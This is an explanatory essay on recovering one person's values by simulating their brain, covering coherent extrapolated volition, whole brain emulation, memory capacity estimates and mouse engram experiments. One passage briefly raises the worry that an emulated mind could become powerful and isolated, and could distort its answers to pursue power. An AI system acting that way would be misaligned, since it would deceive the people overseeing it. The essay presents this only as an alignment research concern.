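# Simulating a Person's Brain to Recover Their Values

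## What it means to recover someone's values from a simulated brain

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue goals people would endorse, and one of its oldest difficulties is telling a machine what a person values. Some researchers propose modeling the brain of one person, the subject, in enough detail that the model contains the subject's values, and then extracting them. Nobody has simulated a human brain in nearly that much detail, so the literature is mostly argument, with measurements from much smaller brains where they exist.

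The obvious alternative is for the subject to write the values down. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explained why this would probably fail. Picture a person's values as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person values more. Suppose it is a sum with one term for each drive:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

The number 245 is a placeholder for "hundreds". If someone writes ten commandments for an AI, they amount to rough versions, V₁ to V₁₀, of the first ten terms. Each V differs a little from the U it stands for, which is already a problem. A worse problem is that the terms from U₁₁ onward are missing, so an AI that maximises the ten will give up any amount of the rest for a small gain in those ten. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that sacrifices people's liberty to keep them from harm. He also concedes that human psychology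 does not run on utility functions, so even the complete formula is an approximation.

Taking the subject's requests at face value does not help much either. In the same essay, a man called Fred wants a diamond, guesses wrongly that it is in box A, and asks for box A. Yudkowsky calls the request for box A Fred's decision, and his wish for the diamond, which is actually in box B, his volition. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve, explaining that Steve hurts people and somebody must stop him. If we could inspect Fred's mind, we would find that he hates Steve and that his explanation is a rationalisation. We would also find that he sincerely believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and that he hopes to be free of it one day. If his hatred were reduced, he would be horrified at what he had planned.

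An interview wouldn't reveal most of this, because Fred's account of his motives is wrong. A perfect textbook of human psychology wouldn't include it either. It would explain how grudges work, but not that Fred has one against Steve or what Fred thinks of people who act on grudges.

The approach assumes that these facts about Fred are physically in his brain, since his brain produces his choices and everything he says about right and wrong. This is easy to accept, but it doesn't imply that his values are in one place or in a form anyone could read. His brain alone also isn't always enough to specify what he wants, since Fred's wish is about a diamond that exists outside his head.

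### Neurons, policies and emulations

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out a brief electrical pulse when those signals add up strongly enough. It passes the signal on at synapses, junctions whose strength varies and changes with experience. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, according to a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses. It shows the wiring but leaves out much of how each cell responds to the signals it receives.

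An agent's policy describes what it would do in every situation, including situations that never come up. Fred's policy has him mistakenly choosing box A, even though his utility function ranks the diamond above an empty box. A model that reproduced Fred's policy perfectly would also reproduce his errors, and somebody would still have to work out which of his choices were errors.

How a model produces its behaviour also matters. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, define an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". They contrast it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The diary model can imitate the writer's style and repeat the writer's opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most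 likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The reason they give is that a diary holds far less information than it would take to single out the brain that wrote it, so many different brains could have produced the same pages. If two of those brains differ on something the writer never wrote down, we can't tell from the diary which one is the writer's.

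Zanichelli and colleagues separate whether a model counts as an emulation from how faithful it is, meaning how closely its predictions match the biological original. Modelers also have to choose a level of detail, and one that is fine enough to predict how a fly walks may be far too coarse to predict a person's loyalties.

### Computing, asking, defining

With a good model of the subject, researchers could compute values from its internals. A program would identify which simulated brain states amount to beliefs and which to desires, without anyone questioning the subject. MetaEthical.AI, presented in *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, takes this approach. It assumes unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. The AI then attributes beliefs and values to a brain in two stages, beginning with the syntax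 of its mental content (roughly, the form of the thoughts before their meaning). This requires a theory of what makes a physical state a value, precise enough to program.

They could instead run the model and ask the simulated person, who would think about the question for an afternoon or for years and then answer in words. Nobody would need a theory of value, because the simulated person would interpret their own values, as people do when a friend asks what they really want. But the simulation would have to be able to remember, reason and learn for as long as the question takes, and remain the same person throughout.

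Or they might never run the model. The AI's goal would then be to do what this person would conclude is best under specified conditions, with both the person and the conditions defined mathematically. The AI would reason about the likely conclusion without computing it, much as anyone can tell that 7 to the power of a trillion is odd without calculating the number. This requires a definition that picks out the right person, and an AI that can guess the conclusion well enough to act on it.

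A model may suit one of these uses and be useless for another. Most existing brain simulations are frozen models, whose connection strengths never change. According to the 2026 memo, a frozen human emulation would probably behave plausibly for seconds or minutes at most. That might be enough for a program that reads values off the stored connections, but not for a simulated person who has to spend a year thinking about a moral question.

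### From 2004 to 2025

The idea developed in two overlapping communities that did different work. One wanted to specify goals for AI, and its starting point is Yudkowsky's 2004 essay on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He proposed that a powerful AI should begin by working out what humankind would want if people had more knowledge, could think more quickly, had spent longer growing up together and were closer to "the people we wished we were". The AI would extrapolate each person's volition and act where the results agree. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so agreement would not be decided by majority vote.

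Yudkowsky named three quantities that limit how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability: a person's future wishes may depend on things nobody can compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a man would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is today. All three should weaken the AI's licence to act more than they weaken its duty to refrain. For example, he wrote that if our far-extrapolated selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow today, that may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with it but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have.

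He meant CEV as a first step that humankind's own extrapolated wishes could replace, and he warned that he might scrap it within a year. In the essay, the AI takes in knowledge about Fred, which might include "a complete readout of your brain-state", does "something complicated", and produces Fred's volition. The brain model is an input, and the essay does not explain how to get one or how to turn it into a volition. Recovering one person's values is a smaller job than CEV because it doesn't require agreement between people, but it still requires some position on extrapolation, at least to decide whether Fred's values include killing Steve.

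The other community came from neuroscience and computing. In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford held a workshop for specialists in brain scanning, neurobiology and computing on "one-to-one modelling of the function of the human brain" (Oxford Martin School, *Workshop*, 2007). *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the resulting roadmap, treated emulation as an engineering problem and set out the levels of detail at which somebody might attempt it.

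On 21 April 2012, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published *A formalization of indirect normativity*. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a goal by naming a process that would determine the right one. Christiano (2012) defined a subject mathematically from data about a real person's brain, imagined that subject deliberating with vast computing power, and made the outcome the AI's goal. He did not consider this an adequate solution to controlling AI, but claimed that, to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction.

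Zanichelli and colleagues returned to the engineering seventeen years after the roadmap. They report that simulations on large computer clusters approach the human brain in scale, though with much simplified biology, and that no method has yet recorded every pulse of every neuron in any animal's brain. They list alignment as one motive among several, since an AI built like a human brain might be easier to align with human values. Their report is the most thorough recent account of the technology, but it expressly leaves out personality preservation, the one property that value recovery depends on. Max Schons, who led the project, wrote in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that he came to the subject hoping brain data would bring AI closer to our values, and that he is now less certain it will.

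### Uploads, workers and inherited motives

Brain emulation is best known as a way to survive death. Sandberg and Bostrom mention backup copies and "digital immortality" as possibilities if the questions about ethics and personal identity can be settled. Value recovery doesn't depend on the identity questions, because the model need not be conscious or count as Fred. In Christiano's scheme, it need never run. But value recovery is stricter about changes in values. People's values can change greatly between twenty and sixty, and they regard this as growing up, so someone who paid to be uploaded might still be satisfied if the upload's politics drifted. An upload that drifted this way would be no use for finding out what the subject valued on the day of the scan.

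Emulations might also be a source of labour. In *Whole brain emulation*, Oesterheld follows the economist Robin Hanson in calling them "ems". They are by assumption functionally equivalent to human brains, so they could do human work. But the 2026 memo estimates that running one emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and its author doubts that emulations could ever compete with purpose-built AI. That price might be acceptable for value recovery, which needs one subject and a limited number of answers.

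A more awkward objection in the memo is that emulations may reveal little about human values that we could not learn more easily from living people and language models. This seems right for values that most people share. It is weaker for an individual like Fred, because a language model has learned a great deal about people in general but almost nothing about him. We can interview Fred, so an emulation would add only what he cannot or will not tell us. The worth of the project depends on how much that is, and nobody has measured it.

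The best-known safety argument for emulation is that an emulation would have human values without anyone having to specify them. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* gives a version adapted from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It is unclear what goals most kinds of advanced AI have, or whether they have any, but an emulation of an entire human brain would more likely have motives similar to those of the original brain. 80,000 Hours adds that these motives might not last in an environment as strange as a computer, and that humans can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel.

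That second reply is hard to answer. Aggression and the appetite for power are human motives as much as kindness is, and a faithful copy would have them as strongly as the original did. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, point to warfare and to our preference for our own family, party and race. Choosing an admirable subject (their example is Gandhi) raises philosophical problems of its own. An emulation's circumstances could make matters worse. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a true emulation would be "aligned or mostly-aligned" in a sense, but warns that it would also be extremely powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity. A person's decency under ordinary conditions, among people who can answer back, is limited evidence of how their emulation would behave in that position.

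How much this damages value recovery depends on how the simulation is used. A program that computes Fred's values should find both his hatred of Steve and his wish to be rid of it, because a model without the hatred would be less accurate. The danger is greater when the simulated Fred answers for himself, because a man who wants power has a reason to distort his answers. It is greater still when an AI treats his conclusions as its goal. Mineault and colleagues would rather copy only selected good properties of human brains, such as cooperation and robust perception. That may be sensible for building AI, but it cannot recover a particular person's values, because whoever selects the properties has already decided which values count.

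The argument from inherited motives also assumes that the copying is complete. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes what could happen if engineers used machine learning to fill in the parts of the brain they failed to measure. The resulting system could pass for human over thirty seconds, then slowly diverge as learning rules that no human brain uses take over. The loss of an individual's personality would be harder to notice. The 2026 memo interprets current forecasts of a human emulation as describing an aggregate, generic brain that preserves no one's personality. Such a brain might have ordinary human drives, and so pass a test for human motives in general, but lack both Fred's grudge against Steve and his belief that he should not act on it.

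## What the simulation has to contain

To represent a particular person, the simulation has to contain three things: the design that all human brains share; the subject's own memories, goals and habits of thought; and the subject's anatomy. Anatomy includes the brain's regions and cell types, as well as the senses, hormones and the rest of the body that sends signals to the brain. The three overlap, since most anatomy is part of the shared design. But a model could capture any two well and the third poorly, and it would fail differently depending on which one was poor.

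An invented subject helps to distinguish them. Joan gives a tenth of her income to a trust that protects the river where her father taught her to fish. In the last year of his life, he asked her to look after the river, and she promised she would. She isn't rich, and in some years she goes without a holiday so that she can give the money.

### The shared design

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) describes early brain development as a program of gene expression that runs roughly the same way in every member of the species. Joan's brain therefore has much the same parts in much the same places as anyone else's, and some of those parts are heavily involved in what people care about.

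*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) takes from a book by Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven a list of seven emotional systems common to all mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic/grief and play. Care produces tenderness towards offspring and other loved ones, and Sarma and Hay associate it with the ventromedial hypothalamus, deep in the brain, and with the hormone oxytocin. Panic/grief makes separation painful, which drives animals to form relationships. Seeking drives exploration and puts the other systems into action, as when a mother looks for food for her young.

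Joan's promise presumably depends on systems like these. If a model had all her memories but nothing that worked like care or grief, the simulated Joan could tell us that she had promised her father to look after the river, but the promise would hardly move her. She might even predict correctly that the real Joan would keep paying, but she wouldn't want to keep paying.

This part is the easiest to obtain, because researchers can piece it together from many brains, including those of other mammals. But a model that contained nothing else would simulate a human being with no personal history.

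### Memories, goals and habits of thought

The shared design gives Joan the capacity to love a parent and to feel bound by a promise, but it doesn't specify which parent or which promise. Suppose she has an identical twin who moved abroad at nineteen and was never asked to look after anything. The twins have nearly the same genome and very similar anatomy, but the sister gives nothing to the river and thinks Joan is sentimental about it.

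Joan's memories, goals and habits of thought affect her decisions in different ways, which is easiest to see by removing them one at a time. If the model loses the memory of the promise but keeps the goal of protecting the river, the simulated Joan goes on paying. But if an adviser tells her that the same money would do more good on a dirtier river fifty miles away, she might well agree, since she can't think of a reason not to, whereas the real Joan would refuse at once. If the model keeps the memory but loses the goal, the simulated Joan knows what she promised but has to work out again what it requires of her.

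Habits of thought are harder to notice. Joan treats a promise as binding even when the person she made it to can no longer hold her to it, and when one approach disappoints her, she tends to look for another. If the trust turned out to be wasting its money, she would find another way to protect the river. A woman with the same memory and goal but different habits might feel that the scandal had released her from her promise.

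Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, give a concrete way in which a copy could lose such things. When other researchers reconstructed the brain of a fruit fly larva from microscope images, manual proofreading suggested that the reconstruction had missed some synapses. Linssen and Koene warn that errors like this in a human reconstruction could erase or distort memories, and that the result would look like retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury. How bad it would be depends on where the errors fall and how robustly the brain stores information. (The warning assumes that synapses hold long-term memories, which is the usual view, though Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, lists evidence against it.)

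Amnesia for a whole decade would be obvious, but the loss of one conversation might go unnoticed, especially by the simulated Joan. She would still be giving a tenth of her income to the river and could easily invent a reason for it.

### Anatomy and the body

Most of what Linssen and Koene want modelers to consider does not appear in a wiring diagram. They mention glia (brain cells other than neurons), dozens of chemicals that carry signals or adjust how neurons respond to them, and genes switching on and off inside each cell. One of their examples is the COMT gene, which codes for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. Researchers have linked a common variant to better working memory. So two people could in principle have identical wiring diagrams and still differ in how well they hold several considerations in mind at once. Linssen and Koene also think modelers might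 be able to leave some things out, such as the control of local blood flow, because any effect on behaviour would be very hard to detect.

In Joan's case, much of the value's strength comes from her anatomy. Every year she weighs the river against a holiday and chooses the river. If the simulation set her stress hormones or dopamine slightly wrong, the simulated Joan might have every relevant memory and still find, in a bad year, that the promise mattered less than it used to. Hormonal illness can change living people's mood and motivation in the same way while leaving their memories intact.

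The rest of the body raises a similar worry. Joan knows the river partly by its smell and its cold, and she may feel the thought of breaking her promise partly in her stomach. In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), Sarma, Safron and Hay argue for simulating nervous systems together with bodies and surroundings. Their main example is OpenWorm, a project to simulate a roundworm with 302 neurons, in which the simulated neurons drive simulated muscles. They also report a hypothesis that human concepts depend on rich experience of sensing and moving. If it is right, a model without a body might lose some of what Joan means by "river", as well as her feelings about it.

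Nobody has tested this on a simulated person, but ordinary experience suggests that a roughly simulated body might be enough. People who lose their sense of smell, or the use of their legs, don't usually give up their commitments. But their brains still receive many other signals, and they formed those commitments before the loss. A brain simulation that received no bodily signals would be in a state that no living person has been in.

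### A bit budget

The table below compares genomes, brains and memories in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The figures for the genome, the strengths of synapses and the most a person could learn come from Zheng and Meister. The figure for what people do remember comes from Landauer's *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), which derived it from psychological experiments. The wiring figure is calculated from the 2026 memo's counts of neurons and synapses.

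| What is counted | Arithmetic | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The genome | 3 × 10⁹ bases × 2 bits | 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes |
| Which neuron is at the other end of each synapse | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 36 bits | 6.1 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 0.77 petabytes |
| How strong each synapse is | 10¹⁴ synapses × 5 bits | 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 62.5 terabytes |
| The most a person could learn in 100 years | 10 bits a second × 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 4 gigabytes |
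| What an adult remembers | estimate from memory experiments | about 10⁹ bits, or 0.125 gigabytes |

A terabyte is a thousand gigabytes, and a petabyte is a million.

Bases come in four kinds, so each takes two bits. The total covers everything Joan inherited, including the tiny fraction that differs from other people's. Zheng and Meister consider it a vast overestimate, because few bases encode genes and not every possible genome would produce a working brain. In an unpublished manuscript, *Information content of human intelligence and life*, Smith (2006) estimates that only 6 or 81 kilobytes, depending on the assumptions, would describe whatever makes humans intelligent and other animals not. I would not put much weight on either number, but the genome is a short description by any of these estimates.

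The genome can be short because it contains instructions for growing a brain rather than a description of the finished one. Those instructions act over years, in an embryo and then a child, and nobody can compute the finished brain from them. Even someone who could would be as likely to get the brain of Joan's identical twin sister as Joan's, because the two share a genome.

The wiring list is long because it has to identify so many cells. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(86 × 10⁹), or about 36 bits. If the list goes through the brain neuron by neuron, each synapse needs only the identity of the cell at its other end. The 36-bit figure is naive because it allows any neuron to connect to any other, when most can reach only a small fraction of the brain. *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) assumes a local pool of a million candidates, which needs only 20 bits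 and would cut the list to 0.43 petabytes. But it adds bits for each synapse's position on the cell and its current state, bringing the figure to about 50 bits per synapse and the total back above a petabyte. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* allows only 5 to 10 bits per synapse for wiring and strength together, or 0.1 to 0.2 petabytes for Joan. Even the lowest of these totals is more than a hundred thousand times the size of the genome.

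### Why a person remembers so much less than a brain could hold

Landauer estimated how much people remember from their test results rather than from their synapses. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains that he analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were true/false or multiple choice, so even a vague memory would help. Often a second group, who had never seen the material, took the same test to show how many answers people could guess. Landauer divided the amount people had retained by the time they had spent on the material, and got about two bits a second whatever the material was. Over seventy years of sixteen-hour days, that comes to 2.9 × 10⁹ bits before any forgetting.

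Landauer also tried other methods, including a dictionary study of how many words Stanford students knew. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) reports that his estimates were all on the order of 10⁹ bits.

For pictures, Landauer assumed that the brain labels each one with a random code, and that people make mistakes when two pictures get the same code. The error rate then shows how long the codes must be. According to *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood*, adults in a later experiment chose the right picture 93% of the time, which on this model requires 13.8 bits per picture. With 14 bits, Joan could pick out a photograph of her river from thousands of others. Those bits don't include what the river means to her, because the test measured only whether people could recognize pictures.

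Landauer's figure is therefore probably too low for recovering values. Merkle also points out that Landauer didn't measure skills such as riding a bicycle, and habits of thought may be more like skills than facts. Smith puts human memory at 10¹⁰ to 10¹³ bits, based partly on the feats of one memory prodigy, and complains that researchers have measured it very badly. Hunter (1988) responded to Landauer's estimate in *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities*.

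Zheng and Meister estimate an upper limit on how much a person can learn. They find that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits a second, whether they are typing, solving a Rubik's cube or memorising a pack of cards. Somebody who learned at that rate day and night for a hundred years would acquire just under 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister argue that what the brain absorbs without our noticing adds little to this. They cite an experiment in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes altered the wiring of kittens' visual cortex. The kittens had learned that edges lie within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 360, which is only log₂(360/40), or about 3 bits.

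This answer works for regularities that are the same across the visual field, which are what the kittens learned. I find it less convincing for the way Joan's parents talked about money, or the look on her father's face when someone let him down. She may have learned a lot from these without paying attention to it, and nobody has tried to measure how much.

Even so, the naive wiring list is about six million times larger than Landauer's estimate. Some of the difference is waste, because the list uses 36-bit names where shorter ones would do. Some is presumably accidental detail, such as an axon touching one cell rather than its neighbour, that has no effect on what Joan does. Much of the rest may be redundancy. Zheng and Meister calculate that the brain's synapses could hold about ten thousand times more than a person ever needs to store, which leaves plenty of room for inefficient storage.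 Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because their brains have far more capacity than their memories require.

None of this makes the scan smaller. Joan's 10⁹ bits aren't stored separately from the rest of her brain, and nobody knows which synapses a copy could omit without losing the promise. Until someone does, the safe course is to record them all and pay for the computing.

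"Joan gives a tenth of her income to protect the river because of a promise to her father" is under a hundred characters long, and English carries only about one bit per character for a fluent reader, so the sentence contains less than a hundred bits. But Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that a person must learn about 12.5 million bits to become a fluent reader, nearly all of them for the meanings of words. Everyone around Joan learned these meanings too, so an engineer could get them from somebody else. What only Joan knows must therefore be a good deal less than everything she remembers.

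Giving an AI that sentence instead of a model of Joan's brain would fail in much the same way as giving it Yudkowsky's ten commandments. The sentence doesn't determine what she would do about the dirtier river, the wasteful trust, or a year in which her own child needs the money, and she hasn't thought about most such cases. The model has to contain whatever would produce her answers in these cases.

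### How far the particulars matter

Suppose a neighbour of Joan's promised her own father to look after a different river, and an engineer now proposes to divert water from one river to the other. A psychologist could describe the two women identically, because they feel the same kind of loyalty and it comes from the same parts of the brain, yet one wants the diversion and the other opposes it. An AI that understood filial loyalty perfectly still couldn't predict from that alone whether Joan would support the diversion.

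Much of what people value is like this. Parents want *their* children to be safe. They usually want other children to be safe too, but they wouldn't accept a swap. The shared design can explain why people become attached to particular people and places, but because it is shared, it can't explain which ones.

Sarma and Hay put more weight on what the two women have in common. They informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history, and they suggest that the underlying structure may be much simpler than it appears from human society. They support this partly with an example from negotiation theory, in which two friends are choosing a restaurant. One wants Indian food and the other wants Italian. The first likes spice and the second likes noodles, so Thai food suits them both. The friends' positions conflicted even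 though their values were compatible, and Sarma and Hay raise the possibility that many serious human conflicts are similar.

Some attachments to particular things are probably positions rather than values. If Joan gave to the river only because she loves wild places, the trust might persuade her to support another river, and the conflict with her neighbour would go away. But she made her father a promise about this river, so even a better one would be no substitute. The particular river is the value for Joan, though it would be only a position for some other people. Whether it is a position or a value depends on the person, and nobody can tell which from the brain circuitry she shares with other mammals.

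Sarma and Hay acknowledge that mammalian values are not the same as human values. They offer the shared circuitry as a starting point for an AI that would then learn from watching people. They argue that an AI that already knows that mammals grieve and care for their young should need fewer examples, and so make fewer harmful mistakes while it learns. That seems plausible, but they don't test it. In their later paper, Sarma and colleagues add human elaborations such as family membership, storytelling and gift giving, which come closer to Joan's case. They also admit that doubts about reproducibility in biology and psychology are a key obstacle to the whole approach. Neither version has a separate place for one person's history, which is the part that value recovery is about. The AI would have to learn that history later, through observation.

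Christiano gives a different reason to doubt that a complete model is needed. In an online discussion of his proposal, he argued that a definition of a human mind should be used only to identify a person, not to specify values. The AI would then be instructed to do what that person wants, which may simply mean asking them when the time comes. He thinks this target is much less fragile than a direct statement of values. He also argued that if small errors in a brain model lead to bad predictions, as people often worry, then observations will quickly rule out the wrong models, making it easier to specify a person precisely.

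If Joan is alive, the model needs much less detail. It could leave out the river altogether, as long as it was good enough to identify her, because the AI would go to her and she would tell it about her promise. The AI would still need the particulars, but it would get them from Joan's own memory. This doesn't help with what she can't or won't say, and she can't answer at all once she is dead. Christiano allows that the AI might ask her inside a hypothetical simulation. In that case the simulated Joan is the only Joan to ask, and if she doesn't remember the promise, she will reason carefully from the wrong starting point.

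His argument about errors also depends on someone observing the behaviour that reveals them. The model that includes the goal but not the promise correctly predicts each monthly payment to the trust. It goes wrong only when someone mentions the dirtier river, which may never have happened in Joan's life.

The pointer view suggests that some details are easier to replace than others. A simulated Joan who had forgotten the name of the river could find it on her bank statements, and if her father had put his request in a letter, she could read it and recover much of what she had lost. She couldn't recover how she weighs an old promise against a new need this way, because she never wrote that down and probably couldn't have.

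## How a brain holds memories and goals

Joan has remembered her father's request for years, through sleep and through weeks when she thought about other things. Something in her brain must have changed when he asked, and stayed changed. Neuroscientists call such a lasting change an engram, a word the German zoologist Richard Semon coined early in the twentieth century. In mice, they can find some of the cells that hold a particular engram and activate them to trigger the memory. They know much less about how a brain holds a goal, and most of what they say about it is theory.

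### Switching on a memory in a mouse

*Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) describes early attempts to find an engram. Karl Lashley damaged different parts of rats' cortex, tested the rats in a maze, and concluded that memories have no particular location in the cortex. The surgeon Wilder Penfield applied small currents to his patients' medial temporal lobes, which contain the hippocampus, and 8% of the patients reported vivid memories. Henry Molaison, whose surgeon removed much of his hippocampus to treat epilepsy, could no longer form memories of new events. The findings from Penfield's patients and Molaison suggested that the hippocampus was a good place to look for engrams, but nobody could tell which of its cells held which memory.

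The most direct test is to activate the cells artificially and see whether the memory comes back. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) were, to their knowledge, the first to do this, in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*. Neurons switch on a gene called c-fos soon after a burst of activity, and in these mice the same switch also produced tTA, a protein that can turn on a second gene. The researchers used a virus to put that second gene into the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. It codes for channelrhodopsin-2, a membrane channel that opens under blue light and makes the neuron fire.

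The drug doxycycline stops tTA from working. As long as the mice ate it with their food, no cells acquired the channel. When the researchers took the drug away, neurons that became active acquired the channel and kept it for at least five days, so the researchers could make those neurons fire again by shining light through an optical fibre. The main experiment went as follows:

1. Twelve mice, on the drug, visited chamber A for five days with the light sometimes on and sometimes off. They hardly ever froze, which is how a frightened mouse behaves.
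2. The researchers took them off the drug for two days, then put them in a different chamber, B, and gave them electric shocks paired with a tone. This tagged the neurons that were active.
3. With the mice back on the drug, the researchers returned them to chamber A, where nothing bad had ever happened to them, and turned the light on and off for five more days.

The mice now froze about 15% of the time when the light was on, and significantly less when it was off. Mice that had the same routine without shocks had just as many light-sensitive cells, but the light didn't make them freeze. It also didn't affect mice whose tagged cells made only a fluorescent protein, so the light itself wasn't causing the fear. For another group, the researchers tagged the cells active in a harmless third chamber, then gave the shocks in chamber B while the drug prevented further tagging. These mice had a fear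 memory, but their light-sensitive cells belonged to the memory of the harmless chamber, and the light had no significant effect.

Freezing 15% of the time suggests weak recall, since mice returned to the place where they were shocked typically freeze about 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues raised freezing to 25% by taking mice off the drug for one day instead of two, which tagged fewer irrelevant cells, and to 35% by stimulating both sides of the brain. They claim only that activating these cells is enough to cause recall. Other parts of the hippocampus may hold engrams for the same event, so a mouse might be able to recall it without these cells.

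When the drug used for tagging takes a day or two to clear, neurons active during whatever else the mouse does in that time are tagged too. Pouget, Morier and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, used a faster method, which tags a neuron only if it is active while a light is on. They used it to tag cells in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, during just one part of the experience: before the shocks, during them, while the mouse was freezing afterwards, or while it was moving between freezes. The next day, in a neutral place, the mice froze only when the activated cells were those tagged during the shocks or the freezing. Silencing those cells in the original chamber also weakened natural recall, while silencing the others did not.

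A mouse needs the time before the shocks to learn what the place is like. When Pouget and colleagues silenced CA1 during that time, the mice remembered less the next day. Surprisingly, reactivating the cells that were active then did not bring back any of the memory. Cells can evidently help form a memory even if reactivating them later does not revive it.

These experiments show by direct intervention that some memories depend on particular cells, but they don't provide a way to read Joan's. The researchers knew what the tagged cells stood for because they had tagged them while the memory was forming. Nobody tagged Joan's neurons on the day her father asked about the river, so someone examining her brain now would have no label to show which of its billions of cells were active that day. They would also have to look in many places, because *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single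 memory are distributed* (2022) found engrams for one fear memory in several regions. The paper also notes that timing matters, because cells in CA1 and the prefrontal cortex respond better to four flashes of light a second than to the twenty that work in the dentate gyrus.

### What the memory is made of

Most neuroscientists think that learning changes engram cells mainly at their synapses. The review *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams* (2021) describes experiments that coloured synapses differently depending on whether the cells on either side had been active during learning. After fear conditioning, synapses between engram cells in the hippocampus were larger and more densely packed. In mice with a version of Alzheimer's disease, learning failed to add the usual synaptic contacts to engram cells, and the mice remembered poorly. Artificially strengthening those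 cells' synapses improved the memory.

It is harder to say whether the memory lies in the strength of the synapses or in which cells they connect. In *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015) gave mice a drug that stops the brain from making new proteins, which it needs to strengthen synapses for the long term. The mice then failed to show the memory, and their engram cells lacked the usual strengthening. But when the researchers activated those cells with light, the mice remembered. The cells had kept their specific connections to each other, so Ryan and colleagues propose that the pattern of connections stores the memory and that strong synapses let the brain retrieve it.

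Later experiments at MIT support this. In amnesic mice, weak light produced only partial recall. When the researchers boosted an enzyme that increases the number of synaptic contacts on the engram cells, these "silent" engrams began to work normally. But the evidence is indirect, because the connections survived along with everything else inside the cells, and any of it might have held the memory.

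If the proposal is right, a simulation with the correct wiring but the wrong synaptic strengths could contain Joan's memory of her promise, yet the simulated Joan would be unable to recall it. From the outside, this would look exactly as if the memory were lost, but someone who knew it was there could adjust the strengths until she remembered.

Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, accept that the vast majority of studies give synapses some role in memory storage, but consider the case inconclusive. One difficulty is that memories can survive large changes in synapses. Hippocampal neurons lose many of the tiny spines on which synapses sit when cooled, and regrow them in the same places when warmed. People keep their memories through operations in which surgeons cool the body deeply and stop the circulation. Something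 must preserve the memory, or at least the instructions for rebuilding the spines, in the meantime.

A particular kind of molecule might hold memories. Most proteins in a synapse last for days or weeks, so a memory that lasts for decades has to outlast the material that holds it. John Lisman proposed in 1985 that an enzyme could solve this problem by activating copies of itself, according to the obituary *In memoriam* (2018). A group of such molecules could stay switched on even as the cell replaced them one by one, because the active ones would switch on the new ones. He came to favour an enzyme called CaMKII. Todd Sacktor and André Fenton argue for another enzyme, PKMζ. Serrano, Friedman and colleagues (2008) claim in *PKMζ Maintains Spatial, Instrumental, and Classically Conditioned Long-Term Memories* that it maintains several types of memory. Both enzymes act at synapses, so the two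 proposals compete with each other more than with the synaptic theory. The enzymes would still matter to anyone copying a brain, because a map of the wiring wouldn't record which molecules were switched on.

A memory could also be stored partly in a cell's excitability, meaning how readily it fires. Excitability depends on channels throughout the cell's membrane, and learning can change them. Two neurons with identical connections could then behave differently, one firing at a faint reminder of the river and the other only when someone mentions the promise outright. Other candidates include chemical marks on DNA, the insulation around nerve fibres and the mesh of molecules that surrounds some neurons. Several of these could store memories at once, and some may duplicate each other, in which case a copy could contain more errors without losing the memory.

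How a brain stores memories may also change with age. *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1* (Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which young and old mice learned the same fear equally well. In the young mice, the memory depended on strengthening synapses in CA1. In the old mice, it seemed to depend instead on attaching additional inputs to single spines. A memory-reading method developed on young brains might therefore misread the memories of a seventy-year-old.

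### Would a preserved brain be enough?

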